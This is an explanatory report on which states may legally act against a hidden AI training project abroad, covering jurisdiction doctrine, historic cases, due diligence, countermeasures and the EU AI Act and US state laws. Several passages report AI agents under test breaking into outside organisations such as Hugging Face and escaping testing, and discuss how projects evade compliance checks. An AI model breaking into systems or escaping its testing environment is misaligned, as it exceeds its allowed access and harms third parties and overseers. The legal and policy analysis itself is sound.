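# Who can act against a hidden AI project in another country

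## The problem of a hidden project across a border

A covert AI project is the development of an AI system that its makers hide from a government or international body that has, or claims, a right to know about it. Governments routinely deal with hidden activity on their own soil through warrants, police searches and courts. When the computers are in another country, the government that discovers the project has no power to enter the site. The government that does have that power may not know about the project, may have no objection to it, or may be running it.

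### What a project consists of

A large AI model is a mathematical network whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it by feeding it text, code or images, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to narrow the gap. A training run repeats these steps many times, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. The capacity to do this calculation is called compute, and developers get it from specialised AI chips, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. They connect thousands of these chips so that the chips can exchange results during training, and house them in a data centre, a building that supplies power and cooling.

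*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, defines AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. It puts the leading projects of early 2025 at roughly hundreds of thousands of chips. Work of this size takes a lot of time, hardware and money, which is the main reason to think that an outsider could find it and that somebody could stop it in time. But the finished weights are a file that an engineer can copy to another country, and running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training did. The paper acknowledges that a frontier model might be dangerous even if nobody runs it at scale. Closing a data centre therefore stops any training in progress there, but may do little about a model that has already been trained.

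The parts of an AI project can also be in different countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and some of TSMC's machines come from the Netherlands. An AI company can register in one country, employ its engineers in another, and rent chips in a third from an operator with a foreign owner. The chips can also be spread across many locations, and Baker and colleagues count them as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

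A developer can hide a project by concealing the data centre, or by using a known data centre and lying about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems for anyone checking compliance, and they warn that working out a data centre's use takes much more than locating it. A host government may know nothing about the model even if it approved the building, connected the electricity and collected the taxes.

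### Making law, judging and enforcing

Whether another state may act against such a project depends on the kind of action. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, divides a state's legal authority into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law that applies to given people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to bring a person or thing before the state's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience, for instance by search, seizure, arrest or closure.

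The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American living in Lyon owes it a tax return. The United States prescribes when it makes that rule, and it adjudicates if he ignores the rule and an American court hears the case and orders him to pay. Taking his car to cover the debt would be enforcement. A state normally may not enforce its law in another state without that state's consent, so an American officer may not take the car from his drive in Lyon but can go after a bank account he has in Ohio.

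The general rule in the handbook is likewise that enforcement depends on where the property is. The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if its courts had the right to give that judgment. It may, however, enforce a foreign judgment against property inside the United States, even if it had no authority to make the rule behind that judgment.

States have much more freedom to prescribe, meaning to make law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American lawyers and not a treaty, a state may make law about conduct on its territory, its own nationals anywhere, foreign conduct with a substantial effect at home, and certain foreign conduct directed against its security. The handbook adds conduct that harms a state's nationals abroad, and a short list of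 crimes that any state may prosecute, which includes crimes such as piracy, genocide and torture but not training an AI model.

### Four states, one data centre

Suppose a company registered in state A secretly trains a model on 20,000 H100 chips. State B's law covers the chips, the data centre is in state C, and state D fears the result.

| State | Role | What it can lay hands on at home | Likely ground for making law |
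|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home state | The company's registration, and any directors, offices or money that remain there | The company is its national |
| B | Supplier state | The seller of the chips, and future deliveries | The seller is its national, the goods left its territory, or its security is at stake |
| C | Host state | The building, the chips, the power supply, the staff on site | The conduct is on its territory |
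| D | Affected state | Nothing, unless the company has people or property there | Effects on its territory, or a threat to its security |

Only C has both legal authority and police power over the computers. A and B can make rules about the project and punish anyone who comes within their borders. This may hurt the company badly, but the chips can keep running. One country can hold two roles. If an American firm trained its AI on Nvidia chips abroad, the United States would be both A and B.

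D has the strongest motive to act but probably the weakest legal claim until something goes wrong. The *Restatement (Third)* covers conduct that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect in the state that makes the law. The newer *Restatement (Fourth)*, in the wording that H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces from an online legal casebook, covers only conduct that has such an effect. A model still in training has had no effect in D yet, and a company that hopes to sell a product does not intend harm there. The security ground fits no better, because it requires conduct directed against the state, and a reckless project may not be directed against anybody.

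Under Baker and colleagues' definition, the project's use of twenty thousand chips for months is large-scale. But they also suggest that checking might be more practical with a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, and a rule with that threshold would miss this project.

### What the host state knows and wants

C may not know about the project. This is easy to believe of a small country that leases land and electricity to foreign firms, but it is also possible in the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws. China regulates far more but divides supervision among several agencies,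 some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the best experts work in research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models.

A host state that doesn't know about the project needs information its own officials can use, which means more than an address. C's police will need some reason to think that the chips are being used unlawfully, and the project must break a law in C. If C has never regulated the training of AI models, its police have full power over the building but no legal grounds to use it. C would then have to pass a law, which takes time, and a training run lasts only months.

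Or C may know about the project and decline to act. It may want the rent and the jobs, think D's fears are overblown, or suspect D's motives. Developing countries voiced this kind of suspicion during negotiations on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, according to Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who helped negotiate it. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that these countries asked whether the language of AI safety was a way to block their access to the technology, and that some wondered whether another non-proliferation treaty was coming. Better evidence will not persuade a government that thinks this way. It needs a reason to act, such as money, trade pressure or a treaty obligation. Failing that, A and B can put pressure on the company and restrict its supplies until C's refusal matters less.

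If C runs the project, perhaps with A's company as a front, asking C's police to close it means asking the project's owner to close it. C's courts are unlikely to help either. D then has to deal with C government to government, through a bargain, an agreement that already provides for inspection, or coercion. B can still withhold more chips, but 20,000 are already in the building.

From outside, D may find it hard to tell which of these governments it faces, because one that runs a secret project will say it knows of none, just as an ignorant one would. The obvious first step is to tell C, which works well if C is ignorant. If C is the owner, telling it warns the project and may reveal how D found out. D has to guess before it acts, and if it wrongly suspects C and stays silent, it loses the help C might have given.

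### Hidden from a law, or from an agreement

The word "covert" does not specify whom a project is hidden from. In some cases, a company may be hiding a model from a government. The European Union's AI Act, as Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes it, requires developers of general-purpose models that operate in the EU's single market to document technical details for regulators. The EU's AI Office oversees these developers, and fines scale with a firm's worldwide turnover. A developer that sells in Europe and leaves a model out of its paperwork is hiding it from these regulators.

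An international agreement binds states, so the government may be the one hiding the project. Baker and colleagues call whoever has to demonstrate compliance the "Prover", which may be a private institution or a government. A secret state programme may be lawful at home and still breach a treaty, while a company may break C's law where no treaty exists.

Hidden AI projects currently have little to evade except national and EU law. As of December 2026, no treaty in force appears to limit the development of AI, and no worldwide body has a right to inspect it. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it acts for 27 countries, but it applies EU law and has no authority over states outside the Union.

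The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation wider than the EU, has a framework convention on AI that legal scholars count as the first binding international treaty on the subject. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on why the convention has stalled, explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed, but by September 2026 only the EU had ratified. Signatories must meanwhile refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, but that purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty's conference of parties could interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Even if more states ratified, the treaty would not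 get an inspector into the data centre in C.

Talks on weapons have gone no further. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to binding rules, and the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* adds that there is still no binding treaty specifically on such weapons. Even such a treaty would govern weapons that pick and attack targets, not training runs.

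Washington and Beijing have a channel for reporting AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, and an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the understanding on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Neither the channel nor the understanding gives one side a right to inspect the other's data centres. The scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 are forums for discussion. China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, has argued for a treaty body with authority to monitor compliance. That authority would have to be created, and other governments would have to accept it.

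The gap exists partly for technical reasons. A writer for Just Security argues that no credible mechanism exists to verify claims about training runs, which makes treaties hard to sustain, and a writer for UN Today thinks verification is close to impossible. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to programmes for whistleblowers, but acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. None of these writers claims that a full system is ready, so they disagree mostly about what engineers could build in future. Even a perfect system would only detect breaches. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement aside and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements but refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through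 the UN Security Council.

D cannot accuse C of breaking a promise about AI development, because C has made none. D can only point to the laws of A, B and C, and hope that one of them covers the case and that that country's government wants to apply it.

Several kinds of evidence, of varying strength, help show who could act. International law determines what a state may lawfully do abroad, but not what it will do. National laws already in use, particularly American controls on chip exports, help show how much a government can achieve from home. The record of weapons inspection shows what states have agreed to let outsiders see, and what followed when they refused. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology is the closest precedent for a private scheme spread over many countries, although the differences between centrifuge parts and chips limit the comparison.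 Studies of detection estimate what an outsider could notice, but most of these estimates have not been tested against a determined hider. Past sabotage and air strikes show what states have done without consent, whether or not the law allowed it. Draft agreements on AI are the weakest evidence of how a host state would behave, because no state has yet been bound by one.

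## What international law allows a state to do about conduct abroad

A state's police powers stop at its border. Lawyers usually trace the modern form of this rule to the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 Lotus judgment, which concerned a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one.

### The Lotus case

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the captain of the Turkish ship for manslaughter. A criminal court sentenced Demons, who was French, to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, the forerunner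 of the International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges split evenly in September 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. It also held that a state may, within its own territory, apply its laws to people and acts abroad, with "a wide measure of discretion" that only specific prohibitions limit. Turkey had not enforced anything abroad, because the police arrested Demons in Constantinople.

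The ban on enforcement abroad still stands. However, most international lawyers now reject the wide freedom to legislate and think that a state needs a recognised connection to the conduct, which is closer to what France argued. States also reversed the outcome for ship collisions. Under a 1958 convention, and now under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state of the accused officer's ship or his own state may prosecute him. Turkey could have won without such a wide freedom, because the judges treated a ship on the high seas as equivalent to the territory of its flag state, so the Frenchman's negligence counted as having taken effect in Turkey.

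For a data centre in C, the dispute over the Lotus case therefore affects which states may pass laws about the project, but not who may enter the building.

### Grounds for making law

Territory gives C the clearest claim to jurisdiction, but A may have a territorial claim too. If the company's engineers work in A and send their training code to machines in C, part of the conduct happens in A. In the Lotus case, the judges accepted that both states could prosecute the whole event because the carelessness was on one ship and the deaths on the other. A could therefore rely on territory as well as nationality, and its police could search the engineers' office.

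Nationality lets A regulate the company wherever it trains its models. The company can weaken A's authority by having a subsidiary registered in C own the data centre, because that subsidiary is C's national. A can still order the parent company to use its control over the subsidiary, although C may object that A is governing one of C's companies through its owners. D can also rely on nationality if any of its citizens work on the project. It could make that work a crime and arrest them when they come home.

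B is connected to the chips, not to the training. It can clearly regulate a sale by one of its own firms. Its right to keep regulating the chips after they change hands abroad is more contested, because goods have no nationality.

The protective ground covers foreigners who attack a state's basic interests from abroad, for instance by spying or forging its currency. Even opponents of the Lotus judgment accepted it. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* says that a state's criminal law cannot reach what foreigners do in other countries, except for offences against the state itself, its security or its credit. D could use this exception if the project was building a tool to break into D's power grid. If the exception also covered careless developers of general-purpose models, every state could invoke it against every large AI project in the world.

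The effects ground helps D more, at least once harm has occurred. Demons didn't intend to hurt anybody, yet the judges let Turkey rely on the effects of his negligence. A developer in C whose badly tested model shut down hospitals in D would be in much the same position. But the Boz-Kourt had already sunk when Turkey prosecuted, so the judgment does not help D act before any harm is done.

### Crimes that any state may prosecute

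Universal jurisdiction lets a state try a short list of crimes, including piracy and genocide, even if it has no connection to them. The suspect and victims can all be foreigners, and the crime can have taken place in another country. Piracy was an early case because pirates worked outside every state's territory, and there might otherwise have been no state to try them. Governments accepted the later crimes because they agreed that these acts offend against all states and that the people responsible should not find refuge anywhere. Some of that agreement is in treaties. The 1984 Convention against Torture, for example, requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

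Governments have been reluctant to lengthen the list, partly because the power is easy to misuse. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned that it could lead to a tyranny of judges and show trials of a state's enemies. Belgium passed a broad law of this kind in 1993, and in 2001 its courts convicted four Rwandans over the genocide in their country. People soon filed complaints against the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and Belgium cut the law back in 2003. In 2002 the International Court of Justice had ruled against Belgium over an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, holding that other states cannot arrest a serving foreign minister. If C's government ran an AI project, its most senior ministers would have the same protection while in office.

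Dangerous AI development is a poor candidate for universal jurisdiction. Governments have no agreed definition of it, many of them want large AI projects on their soil, and they may disagree about whether a particular training run is dangerous or ordinary industry. No government or treaty body appears to have proposed universal jurisdiction over it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), suggests that the United Kingdom might extend its jurisdiction abroad to more crimes that such agents facilitate. This would extend the reach of British law but give other states no rights. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that more than 300 experts and 90 organisations have called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of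 2026. Even with such an agreement, governments would have to go further to make crossing a red line a crime that any country's courts could try.

Adding AI development to the list would let D arrest the project's engineers if they landed at one of its airports, but D still could not arrest them in C.

### The seizure of Adolf Eichmann

A state can have good grounds to prosecute someone without having the right to arrest him abroad. Few would deny that Israel had a strong claim to try Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. But it had no right to arrest him in Argentina, where he was living under a false name. Israeli agents seized him there in May 1960 and flew him to Israel.

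Argentina demanded that Israel return Eichmann. When Israel refused, Argentina took the matter to the UN Security Council. The Latin American states agreed that Argentina's complaint was valid because Israel had used "illicit and clandestine" means, as The Southern Israelite's *Security Council to Decide On Argentine-Israel Problem* (1960) reported. Argentina's delegate told the Council that his government was complaining about the violation of its own rights, not defending Eichmann's crimes or seeking immunity for him.

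The UN Security Council adopted resolution 138 on 23 June 1960 by eight votes to none. Poland and the Soviet Union abstained, and Argentina did not take part. In the resolution, printed in *Question Relating to the Case of Adolf Eichmann* (1960), the Council said that violating a member state's sovereignty was incompatible with the UN Charter and warned that such acts could endanger international peace if repeated. It asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" but did not ask it to send Eichmann back. Argentina and Israel declared the dispute closed that August, and Israel tried Eichmann in 1961 and hanged him the following year.

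So Israel kept Eichmann and faced only modest diplomatic consequences. The case offers limited encouragement to a government that wants to carry off a hidden project's chief engineer or a copy of its weights, because the UN Security Council also recorded the universal condemnation of the Nazi persecution of the Jews and the wish of people in all countries to see Eichmann in court. D could not expect the same sympathy over a model that C regards as a commercial product. Closing a data centre would also mean overpowering its guards and disabling thousands of machines, which comes much closer than an abduction to violating the separate ban on the use of force.

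### What the host state owes other states

C's exclusive power over its territory comes with duties. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because nobody could have laid them without the Albanian authorities knowing, and Albania had warned no one. The court said every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

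The word "knowingly" matters a lot for AI. The judges refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the water. But they recognised that a victim cannot easily investigate inside another state, so they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts would have seen the minelaying.

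Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent. Britain later argued that it had needed the mines as evidence, but the court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. The court also confirmed that Britain had lost ships and men because of Albania's breach of international law, but this did not give Britain the right to collect evidence in Albanian waters. Britain won damages, which Albania settled only in the 1990s.

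The no-harm rule came from this case and others. It requires a state to use the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to the environment of another state. The standard is due diligence, so the state must make a proper effort but does not have to succeed. The International Court of Justice described this standard in detail in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that the UN General Assembly had requested. A diligent state takes appropriate measures, including precautionary ones where necessary, and bases them on scientific information and international standards. It assesses risks, and it notifies and consults other states where appropriate. It also enforces its rules with some vigilance, so C could not meet the duty just by passing a law. The effort required depends on each state's capabilities.

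C could breach this duty even if its officials had no part in the harmful activity. A state may breach its climate obligations by failing to regulate private companies adequately, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) explains. The ICJ's advisory opinion is not binding, but another law firm's summary, Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), calls it authoritative guidance on obligations that states already have.

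### Whether the duty covers a dangerous AI project

Suppose D gives C good evidence that a company is training a dangerous model in C. C can no longer say that it didn't know, and it can act by inspecting the building, demanding documents or cutting the power. If the model could do serious damage in D, the argument goes, C must do what it reasonably can to prevent this, and must close the project if nothing milder will work.

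*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), makes the bolder argument that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even without proof of danger. It bases this obligation on the precautionary principle and the right to life. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the paper's view, this has become a general principle of international law. The right to life, under human rights law, requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

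Other writers are more cautious about the current law. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow the development of AI agents on their territory. Luo (2026) discusses how states could carry out due diligence obligations "where applicable", which leaves open whether those obligations apply.

The weakest point in the case against C is probably the evidence of risk. The International Court of Justice set a stringent standard for climate change because the risk is "indisputably established", and it could cite decades of work by the UN's climate panel. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have no such consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey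 is a good reason for governments to take the subject seriously, but it is little evidence of the risk from the 20,000 chips in C's data centre. The UN's new scientific panel on AI may eventually give states a shared assessment. Until then, C can reply that the Rio Declaration concerns environmental damage, and that shutting down a large business because of a contested forecast isn't obviously cost-effective.

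This reply fails if the danger is concrete, for example if the model has already been breaking into computers in D. C can then recognize the problem without taking a view on human extinction, and the case looks much more like that of the mines in the Corfu Channel.

C may also ask what exactly it has to do. There are almost no standards for training AI models comparable to the limits on what a paper mill may discharge into a river. Luo's partial answer is that a state could exercise due diligence by regulating companies that rent out computing capacity, since they can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access in defined cases. Luo does not claim that these companies owe a general duty under international law. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, would have states carry out mandatory risk assessments before high-impact systems go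 into use, as part of a continuous duty to anticipate harm. But he presents this as a reformulation of due diligence, which suggests that he thinks the existing duty does not require as much. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have not adequately worked out who is responsible for AI harm that crosses borders, or who should pay for it.

The other difficulty is showing what C knew or could have foreseen. Albania's lookouts could see boats in the channel, but a data centre looks much the same whatever is running inside. Even if D tells C what it has found, C may accept that the project exists but deny that anyone could have predicted the harm. Just Security points out that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and that the actions of AI agents may be unpredictable.

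It is also unclear whether D can bring a claim before any harm has occurred. In a 2007 case about the genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Lawyers read the 2025 opinion on climate change as allowing a claim once a state's measures are inadequate for the risk, whether or not harm has occurred. To rely on that reading, D would need judges to treat AI training like greenhouse gas emissions, and no international court has yet had to decide whether to do so.

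C therefore probably has to investigate credible evidence of serious danger and take reasonable steps if the evidence holds up. It would struggle to defend a flat refusal to investigate. A duty to close the data centre at D's request would go well beyond what these cases establish.

If C's government runs the project, the conduct is C's own, so D no longer has to show that C failed to supervise somebody else. But D must still find a rule that the project breaks, and no treaty on AI development provides one.

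### Countermeasures and who may take them

If C has breached a duty to D, D may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, until C investigates the project, D might suspend the landing rights that an aviation treaty gives C's airlines.

The articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are the usual statement of the rules. D must first call on C to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible. D may not use force, and it must end the countermeasures when C complies.

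If C turns out to have had no duty to stop the project, or to have done enough, then C committed no breach and D's countermeasures violated the aviation treaty without legal justification. The doubts about due diligence therefore make countermeasures risky for D, especially while the model is still in training.

The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state. A and B may share D's concern without being injured themselves. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the International Court of Justice found that each state owes the international community as a whole an obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm to the climate. Any state may demand that another stop breaching such an obligation. Whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures is still disputed, and the commission deliberately left the question open.

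The answer may not matter much for B, because a state is free to withdraw a benefit it never promised. Unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids it, B can stop selling chips to C, cut voluntary aid or cancel a state visit without showing that C did anything wrong or proving what the chips are doing. International lawyers call this retorsion. It may hurt C more than D's lawful countermeasures would.

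D could instead ask an international court to rule against C, but only if C has accepted that court's jurisdiction. The Security Council can impose binding obligations on C without C's agreement, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes them. Just Security notes that political divisions often prevent the Council from acting.

D could also break international law while looking for evidence. The American legal outlet Lawfare reports that France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, consider any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, regardless of its effects. Other states disagree. If the French view is right, D would break the law by hacking into the data centre just to see what is running there, and C, as the injured state, would have a right to take countermeasures.

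### Facilities at sea or in orbit

A company that put its computers on a ship or a satellite to avoid having a host state would probably just exchange one state for another.

A ship on the high seas falls under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. In the Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice said it would be illegal for a warship that witnesses a collision to send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. An uninvited inspection of a floating data centre would also be illegal. The Convention on the Law of the Sea allows warships to board foreign merchant ships on suspicion of piracy, slave trading and a few other things, none of which resembles training an AI model. A warship may also board a ship that it suspects of having no nationality, so the company would need some state's flag, but it could choose a state that does little to scrutinize the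 ships it registers.

D would then have to approach the flag state, much as it would approach C. Under the convention, if D has clear grounds to believe that the flag state is not exercising proper control over the ship, D may report the facts, and the flag state must investigate. On paper, this duty is firmer than anything D could demand of C, but the drafters had seaworthiness and crews in mind, and the flag state may say that the duty does not cover a computer in the hold.

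A coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. If it has claimed an exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles, it also has exclusive jurisdiction there over platforms built for economic purposes. These would most likely include a platform housing a commercial data centre. Beyond the zone, the legal position of a fixed platform that flies no flag is less certain.

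The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction and control over a satellite to the state that registered it. If several states took part in the launch, they must agree on which of them will register it. The treaty is stricter than the law on land in that states must authorise and continually supervise what their private companies do in space, and they bear international responsibility for it. C can say it didn't know what a company was doing in a data centre on its soil, but a state has much less room for that excuse when it was required to supervise the company's satellite.

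D has no more right to seize or board the satellite than to enter a building in C. Its best chance may be on the ground, because a satellite has to send its results to a ground station, just as a ship needs a port for fuel and repairs. A state can enforce its own law at a port or station on its territory, as Turkey did when the Lotus docked.

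## What national laws can reach from home

Even if a government can't send officers into a foreign data centre, it can act against whatever the project has on its own territory, such as customers, a parent company, a cloud provider that stores the project's files, or an engineer who flies home for a holiday. If the project has no such ties, laws outside its host country pose little threat to it.

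### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's reach over foreign developers depends on their wanting to sell there. Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the Act, wherever the developer is based. A company registered in country A that trains its model in country C and sells subscriptions in Germany must therefore comply, whether or not A and C agree.

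Developers outside the EU must document their models for regulators and must normally appoint a representative inside the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

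The threshold is low enough that the project in C would exceed it. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ calculations in about two weeks.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to correct problems, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission may interview a company's staff. None of these powers allows EU officials to enter a building in C.

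The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered developers' security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about a series of accidents over the summer, in which AI agents the companies were testing had broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned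 of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

This is a poor sign for finding covert projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers and strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, yet the AI Office still depended on what they chose to tell it. An open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about compute, and for evaluations, fines and removal from the market. As of late November, the AI Office appears to have only asked questions.

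### A model that never reaches the EU market

These duties probably don't apply if the company never offers its model in the EU. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that put one on the market. The Commission's guidelines also tie the obligations to when a model first becomes available in the EU. The AI Office had said it would clarify what developers must do before then, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

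The Act could still apply to a hidden model that a company never releases. In the Commission's view, a model counts as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. If the company in C used its secret model to run an app for European customers, the AI Office would have a good argument that the Act applies. Article 2 also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. But an AI system is a finished application, and this clause does not appear to impose the safety duties for general-purpose models.

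The Commission claims wider authority than Article 2 seems to give it. It told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. This fits Article 2 if the Commission means models headed for the market, because it could then ask how the developer had handled risks during training. It is harder to see how the duties could apply to a model that nobody intends to sell there.

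Agents that broke out during testing have prompted a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers development and testing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews, in a report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, think the current rules leave a gap, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

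For a covert project, this dispute matters only after something has gone wrong. Even on the Commission's reading, the Act gives the AI Office no power to intervene until the model has left the building in C and affected the EU market.

The exclusion for development applies wherever the development happens, so even if the data centre moved to Ireland, the Irish police would need another law to act on. If an EU member state ran the project for its armed forces, it could also invoke the Act's exclusions for defence and national security.

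### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. California's law, in force since January 2026, is better suited to reaching a hidden project than the EU's because its main trigger is training. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not they sell it. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

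New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's definition of a developer has no such condition. But the US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate conduct elsewhere, and California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

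The threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times the EU's. The 20,000 chips in C would need almost five months to reach it, so a shorter run on them would fall below it. A new company with no revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties, regardless of the size of its model.

The California law is most useful when the United States is the home state. BBC's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face attack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and Bonta did not need a foreign government's help to sue.

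### Getting evidence from abroad

Suppose the project rents servers in C from an American cloud company. If US investigators have evidence of a crime under American law, they can ask an American judge for a warrant and serve it on the company in the United States. The company's staff then copy the project's files from those servers and hand them over. No American official goes to C, and C's government may never learn of it.

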